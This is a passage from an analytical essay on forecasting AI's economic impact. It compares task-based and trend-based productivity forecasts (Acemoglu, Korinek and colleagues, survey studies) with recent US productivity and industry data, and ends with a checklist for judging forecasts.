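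This still looks optimistic. Capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of output, so 13.8% more capital costs about half a year's GDP. Building it between mid-2026 and 2030 would take about 14% of GDP every year, on top of the usual investment of roughly a quarter of GDP. The extreme scenario needs 56% more capital, which costs about two years' GDP and would take more than half of GDP every year in extra investment. Foreign investors could pay for some of it, and falling chip prices would help, but the 32.4% figure seems out of reach by 2030 even if AI became as capable as the scenario assumes. The TFP gains depend much less on investment, so they are better for comparing these scenarios with other forecasts.

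### Splitting a 22-fold gap

The extreme scenario's inputs multiply to a TFP gain of 14.4%, compared with 0.66% for Acemoglu's. (The full model gives 13.4%.) MIT Stone Center lists both sets of inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Extreme scenario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed or affected tasks | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 23% | 60% | 2.6 |
| Gain per task, as published | 27% | 0.80 | 3.0 |
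| Labor's share | 53.5% | 60% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 14.4% | 22 |

Most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the extreme scenario arises because the scenario's figures for affected tasks, AI use and the gain per task are each two and a half to three times as large, and the formula multiplies them. No single input explains the gap. Putting any one of the extreme scenario's inputs into Acemoglu's calculation gives a gain of at most 2%, and putting Acemoglu's figure for any one of those three inputs into the extreme scenario still leaves a gain of 5% to 6%.

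The ratio of 3.0 for the gain per task compares different units. Acemoglu's 27% is a cost saving, while 0.80 is a log gain. A 27% saving is a log gain of 0.31, so the ratio in log gains is about 2.5 and the total gap shrinks from 22 to 19. Converting both to cost savings instead (27% and 55%) would shrink the gap to 15.

Comparing yearly gains widens the gap again, because Acemoglu's gain takes ten years, while Korinek and colleagues measure theirs over the six years from 2024 to 2030. MIT Stone Center converts the extreme scenario to an average of 2.1 percentage points a year, about 32 times Acemoglu's 0.066. But the gain in that scenario is only about 0.4% by mid-2026, so nearly all of it comes in the next three and a half years, at about 3.5 points a year.

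The modest scenario reaches about the same total as Acemoglu, 0.7%, but sooner, by 2030. A forecaster who finds Acemoglu's inputs reasonable but expects them to apply sooner would therefore forecast almost twice his annual rate.

The three large ratios aren't independent, since a better model can do more tasks, saves more on each one, and gives firms a stronger reason to adopt it. Affected tasks and the gain per task depend mostly on what AI can do. Together they account for a factor of about 6, compared with 2.6 for adoption, so AI's capability explains more of this gap than adoption does.

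Members of the public disagree most about the gain per task. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it, and how much time it will save. They converted the answers to the same inputs:

| Input for 2030 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks | 20% | 44% | 59% |
| Diffusion share | 22% | 40% | 61% |
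| Log gain per task | 0.09 | 0.44 | 1.02 |

About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on a task that suits it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

The 44% figure for affected tasks depends heavily on how the survey asked the question. Respondents went through a list of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The answers from workers in cognitive occupations implied that AI would be able to do 71% of cognitive work by 2030. When asked about their own jobs, the same workers gave a median answer of 27% of working hours. Using 27% would lower affected tasks to about 17% of the economy and cut the productivity gain by more than half. People may underestimate how much of their own job AI can do, or they may know about parts of it that a list of tasks leaves out.

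### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues consider only cognitive work, so robots add nothing in any scenario. Their scenarios stop at 2030 largely for this reason. An extension to 2036 should include a separate estimate for physical work.

They also leave out most feedback from research. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development can include that only by choosing larger inputs.

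Korinek and colleagues also leave out new products. Their modest and substantial scenarios include new tasks for people, such as checking AI's work, but these only shift income back from capital to workers. They also don't count the value people get from using AI at home, though GDP excludes most of that value too.

These omissions make the gains too small, but leaving out financial trouble makes them too large. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9%, yet people who lose their jobs never cut their spending enough to put others out of work. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* points out that the scenarios also leave out political obstacles, such as opposition to data centers. A recession or a political backlash could easily matter more than robots or new products by 2030, especially if AI spreads quickly, though robots and research probably matter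 more over ten years or longer.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve, and much less about the effects of that improvement. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) while most economists don't. Coey instead attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief in weak links.

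To separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* how fast AI would progress, and then what would happen to the economy at each pace. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. It described three levels of AI capability for 2030:

- Slow: AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
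- Moderate: AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual US GDP growth:

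| Group | Number of people | Growth 2025–2029 | Growth 2025–2029 if progress is rapid | Growth 2045–2049 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Forecasters with strong track records | 38 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Doubts about AI's capability don't fully explain economists' low forecasts. Even when told to assume rapid progress, economists expect growth of 3.5% in 2045–2049, and AI experts expect 5.3%, both far below GATE's 30%. By then, AI would have been ahead of people at most tasks for 15 years or more. The same assumption raised economists' median forecast for 2025–2029 by less than a percentage point, but those years are a weaker test because AI would reach the rapid level only at the end of them.

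Karger and colleagues also measured how much each kind of disagreement and uncertainty contributes to the total spread of economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029:

| Source | Share of the spread |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
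| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% |

They conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. That's true of this group, but the 0.3% is so small partly because these economists expect faster AI progress to add little to growth. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and a quarter put it at 20% or more. Their median growth forecasts are 2.0% for slow progress and 3.3% for rapid progress, so shifting that 13-point gap in probability from slow to rapid progress raises expected growth by less than 0.2 percentage points. For someone who expects rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same shift would add almost 4 percentage points to expected growth.

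The survey shows that persuading most economists that AI will be highly capable wouldn't be enough to convince them of explosive growth. It can't show that capability is unimportant in the wider debate, because people's views on capability and on the economy multiply each other, as the inputs do in the formula.

Economists explained their forecasts mainly by slow and uneven adoption. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. But their own numbers suggest that low expectations for each use of AI matter too. In the rapid case, the median economist expects generative AI to assist 24% of work hours by 2030, up from 3.35% in 2024, and TFP to grow by 2.0% a year instead of about 1%. That is about 5% in extra TFP over five years. The formula then implies a gain per task of

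0.05 ÷ (0.60 × 0.21) ≈ 0.4

or a cost saving of about a third, which is only slightly more than trials of early chatbots found. That seems too low for AI that surpasses people at most tasks. With the extreme scenario's gain of 0.8, the same amount of AI use would raise TFP growth to about 3% a year.

This calculation combines the median answers to separate questions, so it may not match any one economist's view. Assisted hours also exclude work that AI does alone, and firms may spend years reorganizing before the gains appear. Even so, economists' forecasts for rapid progress are probably too low, though by far less than their gap with GATE.

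People may also have stayed too close to past growth because the survey displayed it prominently, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. The public's answers to the two surveys support this. When Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly, the public expected 2.4% a year for 2025–2029. Korinek and colleagues asked about AI's abilities, use and time savings, and the answers imply that GDP will be 8.6% higher by 2030 than without AI, or growth of nearly 4% a year over the same period. The surveys used different people and ran months apart, but the gap suggests that forecasters should try both approaches and explain any difference in the results.

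Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and location, but this changed the results little. The scenarios also combine software with robots, so two people who both assumed rapid progress may have imagined different things.

The survey's slow scenario is already out of date for programming. By November 2026, the best models could finish about half of the week-long software tasks in METR's tests, although freelance jobs are messier than test tasks. If the economists answered again today, they would probably give rapid progress a higher chance, but their growth forecasts might not change much. In a separate panel in February 2026, respondents gave rapid progress a higher chance but made similar economic forecasts.

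### Questions to ask about any forecast

1. What does the number measure? Find out whether it is TFP, labor productivity or GDP, which country it covers, and whether it is extra growth from AI or total growth.
2. Which years does it cover? Convert totals to yearly rates, and check whether a high rate is an average or applies only to the final year.
3. Does the forecaster expect this outcome? Some published figures are only scenarios or the result of a model's default settings.
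4. How much work will AI be able to affect by the end date? Check the date of the ratings, and whether they already exclude work that nobody does with AI.
5. How much of that work will people do with AI? The share of firms or employees who use AI is usually much higher than the share of work they do with it.
6. How much does AI save on each task after checking and failed attempts? Make sure the figure's unit fits the formula. A 55% cost saving, a log gain of 0.8 and a 120% rise in output per dollar are all the same gain.
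7. Does AI assist people or replace them? If it replaces them, ask what other work they do and how productive they are at it.
8. Who pays for the capital? Work out the extra investment as a share of GDP, and compare it with what the country invests now.
9. How much do the remaining tasks hold back the total? This matters little if AI saves 30% on each task and a great deal if it makes tasks almost free.
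10. If the forecast extends a trend, why that series and that period? Ask what connects the series to paid work, and when money, chips or electricity would slow it down.
11. What is missing, and would including it raise or lower the result? Check at least for robots, AI's effect on research, new products, regulation and recessions.
12. Which input would change the result most if it were wrong? Halve it and double it, then ask what data from the next year or two could show which value is closer.

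## Checking the forecasts against productivity data

Forecasts that differ widely for 2035 are almost the same for 2025 and 2026. Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years averages 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, and Arnon expects 0.01 points in 2025. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios all start from the same level of AI use in mid-2026 and barely diverge before 2027. Their formula gives a total gain of 0.25% to 0.4% by mid-2026.

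A path to explosive growth can start just as slowly. For example, AI's contribution could double every year until it reached the 27 points that GATE implies for 2035, though GATE's own path is different. With annual doubling, the contribution would have been less than 0.03 points in 2025 and about 0.05 in 2026, and it wouldn't pass the top of the OECD's 2024 range (0.6 points) until 2030.

Ordinary swings in productivity growth easily hide effects this small. If TFP growth typically lands about one percentage point above or below its average in a given year, and an effect has to be twice the standard error to stand out, then

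years of data needed ≈ (2 ÷ effect in percentage points)²

Detecting Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take about 800 years, compared with 64 years for the OECD's 0.25 and 11 years for its 0.6. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, with about 3.5 points a year from mid-2026 to 2030, would be detectable within a year. These figures are optimistic because they assume the forecaster knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Data up to 2026 can therefore rule out a boom that has already started, but can't distinguish a small lasting effect from the beginning of a large one.

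### US productivity since 2019

The table shows yearly growth in private businesses outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026):

| Period | Labor productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Since 2019, labor productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, and TFP 0.4 percentage points faster. If AI had caused all of this speedup, its effect would already be in the middle of the OECD's range. But TFP growth almost halved in 2025, when far more people were using AI than in 2024.

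Productivity growth in 2026 has been close to the recent average. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, though only 0.3% in manufacturing (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The other three quarters averaged about 1.6%, so a forecaster who took 3.6% as the new trend would overestimate growth by more than a percentage point.

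Recent figures also change after publication. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged. Together with one new quarter of data, this revision raised average labor productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That increase of 0.2 percentage points is almost twice the 0.11 points a year that Acemoglu's forecast implies for AI's effect.

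In their Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth has been small so far. Their main reason is that growth picked up before generative AI (models that write text or code and make images) had spread very far, so something else probably started it. They still expect large and lasting effects later. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, but the 2.1% figure for the year to the third quarter gives no reason to change their conclusion.

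Changes in who is working may explain some of the pickup. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, reports that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from less productive industries such as farming and construction, and that temporary jobs have fallen sharply. If 1% of all hours disappear, and those hours produced half as much as the average hour, output per hour rises by 0.5% even though no individual worker has become more productive. The official adjustment for labor composition captures only part of this effect because it covers age, education and sex but not industry, and it averages over three years.

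### Building AI and using AI

AI can raise GDP in three ways, and most bottom-up forecasts cover only the last:

- Companies build data centers.
- The data centers sell AI services.
- Customers use those services to produce more with the same labor and capital.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) examines how US national accounts record AI investment and production. The treatment of imports matters most for a forecaster who reads the quarterly figures. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center, $6 billion of it on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion. Productivity rises only if the people who built the center produce more per hour than they would have in other jobs.

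Once the center opens, it might sell $4 billion of services a year with 200 employees, or $20 million per employee. Output per worker in its industry jumps. But if the $4 billion only just covers worn-out chips, electricity, wages and a normal return for investors, the jump comes entirely from capital deepening and TFP hasn't risen.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data centers, rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector's growth was also faster than the economy's over the longer period from 2010 to 2026, averaging 7.7% compared with 1.2%.

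The information sector has 1.8% of US jobs, but its workers produced about four times as much as the average worker in early 2024, so it accounts for roughly 6% or 7% of output. Growth 6 points above its usual rate therefore adds about 0.4 points to national growth. That would be over 40% of the amount by which national growth exceeded its average.

Some of the 0.4 points probably comes from AI, since programmers use it more than almost anyone. But the figure doesn't distinguish growth due to programmers writing more code from growth due to data centers adding chips. It also measures output per worker, which rises if a company hands work to contractors in another industry. And one year is a short record for a sector that usually grows this unevenly.

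### Comparing industries that use AI with those that don't

If AI raises productivity, growth should have sped up more in industries that use it more. Highfill and Samuels (2026) test this in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, written for the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that calculates US GDP. They split 61 private industries into two groups and compare how much each group's growth changed after 2021. The high-use group covers the quarter of sectors with the highest AI use in 2022: information, real estate, professional services, company management and education. The other group covers the rest.

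TFP growth in the high-use industries rose by 2.1 points a year relative to the others, with a standard error of 0.6. Labor productivity growth rose by 1.3 points. These are very large effects for 2022 and 2023, when only about 5% of companies said they used AI, including some that had only tested it. If firms using AI produced a tenth of the output in the high-use industries, they would have needed 21 points of extra TFP growth a year to account for the whole 2.1-point rise.

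The averages for each group suggest another explanation:

| | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth, high AI use | 0.7% | 2.0% | +1.3 |
| TFP growth, other industries | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.9 |
| Labor productivity growth, high AI use | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 |
| Labor productivity growth, other industries | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 |

A slowdown in industries that used little AI accounts for nearly all of the labor productivity result and about 40% of the TFP result. Labor input in those industries also grew much faster than before, probably because hotels, restaurants and similar businesses were rehiring after the pandemic. The method assumes that shocks like the pandemic affect high-use and low-use industries equally, which seems wrong for these two years.

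The estimate also depends on which year's data Highfill and Samuels use to measure AI use. With figures from 2018 instead of 2022, the TFP effect falls to 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.0, so it could easily be chance. The high-use group is the same in both years except that finance replaces education in the 2018 data. Highfill and Samuels call the results preliminary. They count every industry equally, whatever its size, and do not separate companies that produce AI from those that use it.

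Other comparisons find a weaker link between AI adoption and productivity growth. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a few industries account for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries with more AI adoption grew faster, but adoption explains little of the change in each industry's contribution to national productivity growth. In August 2026, Syverson (2026) compared sectors' AI adoption in 2025 with the change in their contribution to national productivity growth. The correlation was positive, but he wasn't sure it was more than chance. These studies use overlapping data, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

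### What executives report

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

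Executives may not notice small gains, since sales per employee changes for many reasons. But their answers limit how large the average effect could have been. Even if AI had raised productivity by 5% at the remaining 11% of firms, the average gain would have been 0.55% over three years, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year. That fits the bottom-up forecasts for this period.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%. US executives expect 2.25%, or about 0.7 points a year, which is within the OECD's 2024 range for labor productivity (0.4 to 0.9). The executives know their own firms better than any forecaster, but they have no record of predicting AI's effects, and many have probably read the same optimistic reports. They also expect the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%, so nearly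 all of the expected gain must come from firms that already use AI, most of which haven't benefited yet. Those firms could benefit if they use it for more of their work. When surveyed, the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Why Bontadini and colleagues find a large effect

Bontadini and colleagues reach a very different conclusion from the Federal Reserve staff. They argue that AI is already visible in US productivity figures, and that software accounts for half of the growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2024. Their calculation has two parts:

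1. The production effect is what software companies add by becoming more productive themselves. They make 6.3% of business output, and their TFP grew 5.6% a year, which adds about 0.35 points to national growth.
2. The use effect is what businesses gain from having more software, including research on software. This capital earned 6.9% of business income and grew by nearly 10% a year per hour worked, which adds about 0.67 points.

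Together, software's contributions come to 1.0 point, half of the 2.0% growth in labor productivity. From 2012 to 2017, software contributed 0.4 points of the 0.8% growth. It therefore also accounts for 0.6 points, or half, of the 1.2-point acceleration between the two periods.

The arithmetic is sound, but the calculation covers all software, including payroll systems and airline booking sites. Software also accounted for half of growth before 2017, so that share isn't evidence of an AI effect. The 0.6-point increase is more relevant. Bontadini and colleagues link it to AI because Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. They acknowledge that showing AI caused the acceleration would require more research.

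Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve disagree with Bontadini and colleagues mostly because they focus on generative AI, which few businesses used before 2023. Bontadini and colleagues count productivity growth in 2018 or 2021 as a possible effect of AI, while the Federal Reserve staff treat it as evidence of other causes. The Federal Reserve staff have the better argument about generative AI, because only two of the seven years from 2017 to 2024 came after ChatGPT's release. To raise the seven-year average by 0.6 percentage points, generative AI would have had to add 2.1 points in each of those two years.

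Official capital figures also suggest that the software boom started early. Software added 0.8 points to the growth of business capital in both 2019 and 2024. The contribution from research and development rose from 0.5 to 0.7 points over the same period, and some of that may be the cost of developing AI models.

For the future, Bontadini and colleagues look beyond software to all knowledge that businesses produce and keep using, such as research, designs and marketing. They assume that AI makes producing this knowledge more efficient, so that firms also use more of it:

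extra labor productivity growth = productivity lead × knowledge production's share of the economy × (1 + 1 ÷ labor's share)

The calculation gives 2.5 × 0.15 × 2.67 = 1.0 point a year for the United States, using a lead of 2.5 points a year, a 15% share of the economy and a labor share of 0.6. For Europe, a lead of 1 point and a 10% share of the economy give about 0.3 points a year.

This is a trend extrapolation because its main number comes from a trend, though its result is close to those of the more optimistic bottom-up forecasts. Software's lead in TFP growth over business as a whole rose from 2.1 points a year before 2017 to 4.7 points afterwards. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the 2.6-point increase to generative AI and assume that AI can do about as much for marketing, design and research. If the lead applied only to software, which is 6% of the economy, the formula would give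 0.4 points. The one-point estimate is therefore best read as what AI could add if it improves other knowledge work as much as software improved after 2017. The formula gives no date by which that would happen.

### What the statistics miss

Some of AI's effect may be missing from the productivity data. Bontadini and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's office software. A personal subscription cost $70 a year from 2017, and since January 2025 the AI features have cost another $30. Real output per subscription rises by 43% if statisticians treat the extra $30 as payment for a better product, but doesn't change if they treat it as a price increase. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, possibly in part because companies have added AI features, so measured output may be too low.

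Free services can make measured productivity too low or too high. GDP doesn't include the benefit a family gets from planning a vacation with a free chatbot. When an accountant uses one at work, the extra accounts count as output, but the chatbot doesn't count as an input. Highfill and Samuels explain that measured TFP then rises by more than it should, because it includes any output growth that doesn't come from measured inputs.

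Unmeasured investment can hide gains while firms reorganize, as in the productivity J-curve. National accounts also leave out much of what firms invest in collecting and organizing data. In a survey of about 400 British firms, this investment came to about 10% of business output, compared with 4% for software. If investment in data grew 5 points a year faster than other output and statisticians missed all of it, they would understate growth by about 0.5 points a year. The true error is smaller because they already count some of this work as software or research.

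Recessions and recoveries also distort productivity figures. In 2020, the measured skill of the average US worker rose by 2.8% because so many less experienced and less educated people lost their jobs. Measured skill then fell by 0.8% in 2021 as they returned to work. Comparing 2025 with 2019, rather than with 2020 or 2021, avoids most of this problem.

Better statistics could still change this conclusion, as they helped to do for computers. Economists took about 13 years after Solow's 1987 remark to agree that computers had contributed a lot to growth. In that time, statisticians began to adjust better for shifts in what the economy produces, counted software as investment, and improved their price measures for computers. But computing itself also advanced faster in the 1990s. Measurement errors may therefore hide some gains from AI, but they are unlikely to hide a boom. If AI had added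 3 percentage points to growth in 2025, statisticians would have had to miss more growth than they measured.

### Forecasts old enough to score

The simplest way to forecast productivity growth is to assume that the next period will be like the last. For the periods in the first table, this method gives labor productivity growth of 2.2% for 2000–2007, 2.7% for 2007–2019 and 1.5% for 2019–2025. The actual rates were 2.7%, 1.5% and 2.2%, so the forecasts were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. That is larger than AI's whole contribution in most bottom-up forecasts. Productivity growth could rise or fall by that much for reasons unrelated to AI, so a forecast of total growth needs a similarly large error range.

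Extrapolating from a technology's early contribution works no better. According to Bontadini and colleagues, steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth from 1760 to 1800 and 0.29 points once railways were spreading. In the United States, information technology was already adding 0.67 points a year between 1973 and 1995, before its boom, when overall growth was slow. A technology can therefore contribute substantially even when national growth does not visibly rise.

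Computing also shows that a task count can miss productivity growth in the industry that makes the technology. Highfill and Samuels report that producing information technology was the main source of US TFP growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s, and that economists found limited evidence of wider benefits to the industries using it. A bottom-up forecaster in 1995 who counted only the time computers would save office workers would have left out the largest contribution. Acemoglu's formula could miss similar growth from AI because it doesn't include productivity growth among companies that make chips and models.

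Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes a $400 bet between Erik Brynjolfsson, who expected fast productivity growth this decade, and Robert Gordon, a more pessimistic economist. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from early 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year so far, so he needs about 1.2% a year for the rest of the decade. He is likely to win, but much of his lead dates from before businesses used generative AI, so a win wouldn't prove that AI caused the growth.

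The highest bottom-up forecast in the review by Bontadini and colleagues is McKinsey's 2023 figure of up to 3.5 points a year. If AI had added that much in 2025, labor productivity would have fallen by 1.3% without it, which is hard to believe. The forecast could still come true as a ten-year average, but AI would have to add more than 3.5 points a year in the later years.

So far, bottom-up forecasts of a small early effect agree with the output data for 2025, while trend extrapolation has done well at predicting AI's progress on benchmarks. Cotra's January 2026 forecast, for example, underestimated the length of tasks that AI could finish. These results don't show whether the task counts in bottom-up forecasts include all the important gains, or how quickly the capability that trend extrapolation predicts becomes output, and these questions matter most for 2035.

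### Industry figures that could favor one method

It will take years to tell most of the forecasts apart using national data, but industry data might make this possible sooner. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment*, argues that the Federal Reserve needs to look for early signs in data and in businesses because AI's effect on productivity is still uncertain. The most useful industries for comparing the forecasts are those that use a lot of AI without producing it, such as finance, law and accounting. Software companies and data centers are less useful because both forecasting methods predict gains for them.

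The 2024 figures show little sign of AI. Total factor productivity (TFP) rose in 13 of 21 major industries, led by retail and agriculture, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). Agriculture is one of the sectors that use AI least, yet its TFP rose 4.2%, according to the Bureau's *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024*. Weather alone can move farm output by that much, so one industry's result for one year is weak evidence for either forecasting method.

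The table shows roughly how much extra TFP growth each forecast implies, in percentage points a year. For Acemoglu, it assumes that the whole national gain occurs in the most affected quarter of the economy.

| Industries | Acemoglu | OECD industry model | Growth of 30% by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and professional services | Under 0.3 | 1.4–1.8 on average over ten years | Well above 2 and rising every year |
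| Farming and mining | About 0 | 0.1–0.2 | Several points by the early 2030s |

Physical industries are the best test of the highest forecasts, because even free cognitive work wouldn't produce ten years of 30% growth. If law and finance grow rapidly while construction, farming and transport stay on their old trends, the 30% forecast is probably wrong, though the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues could still be right.

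Productivity data can test the bottom-up method, which estimates each industry's gain by multiplying the share of its work done with AI by the saving per task. An industry that does 20% of its work with AI and saves 30% on it should gain about 6%. If such industries gain 15% instead, the method is missing other sources of gains, such as reorganization or new products. If they gain 2%, the savings found in trials aren't carrying over to ordinary work.

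Spending matters too. If law firms become more productive but their share of spending falls, the Baumol effect is holding back the national gain.

A new version of the BEA study could run most of these tests at once, since pooling many industries reduces the noise. It would need data for years after 2023, as well as finer industry detail and a way to separate AI production from AI use, both of which Highfill and Samuels recommend. It would also need better survey answers, because in 2022 almost a quarter of companies didn't know whether they used AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its industry figures for 2024 in December 2025. If it keeps to that schedule, the figures for 2026 will come out in December 2027. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues should differ substantially by 2028, and the figures for that year would come out in December 2029.
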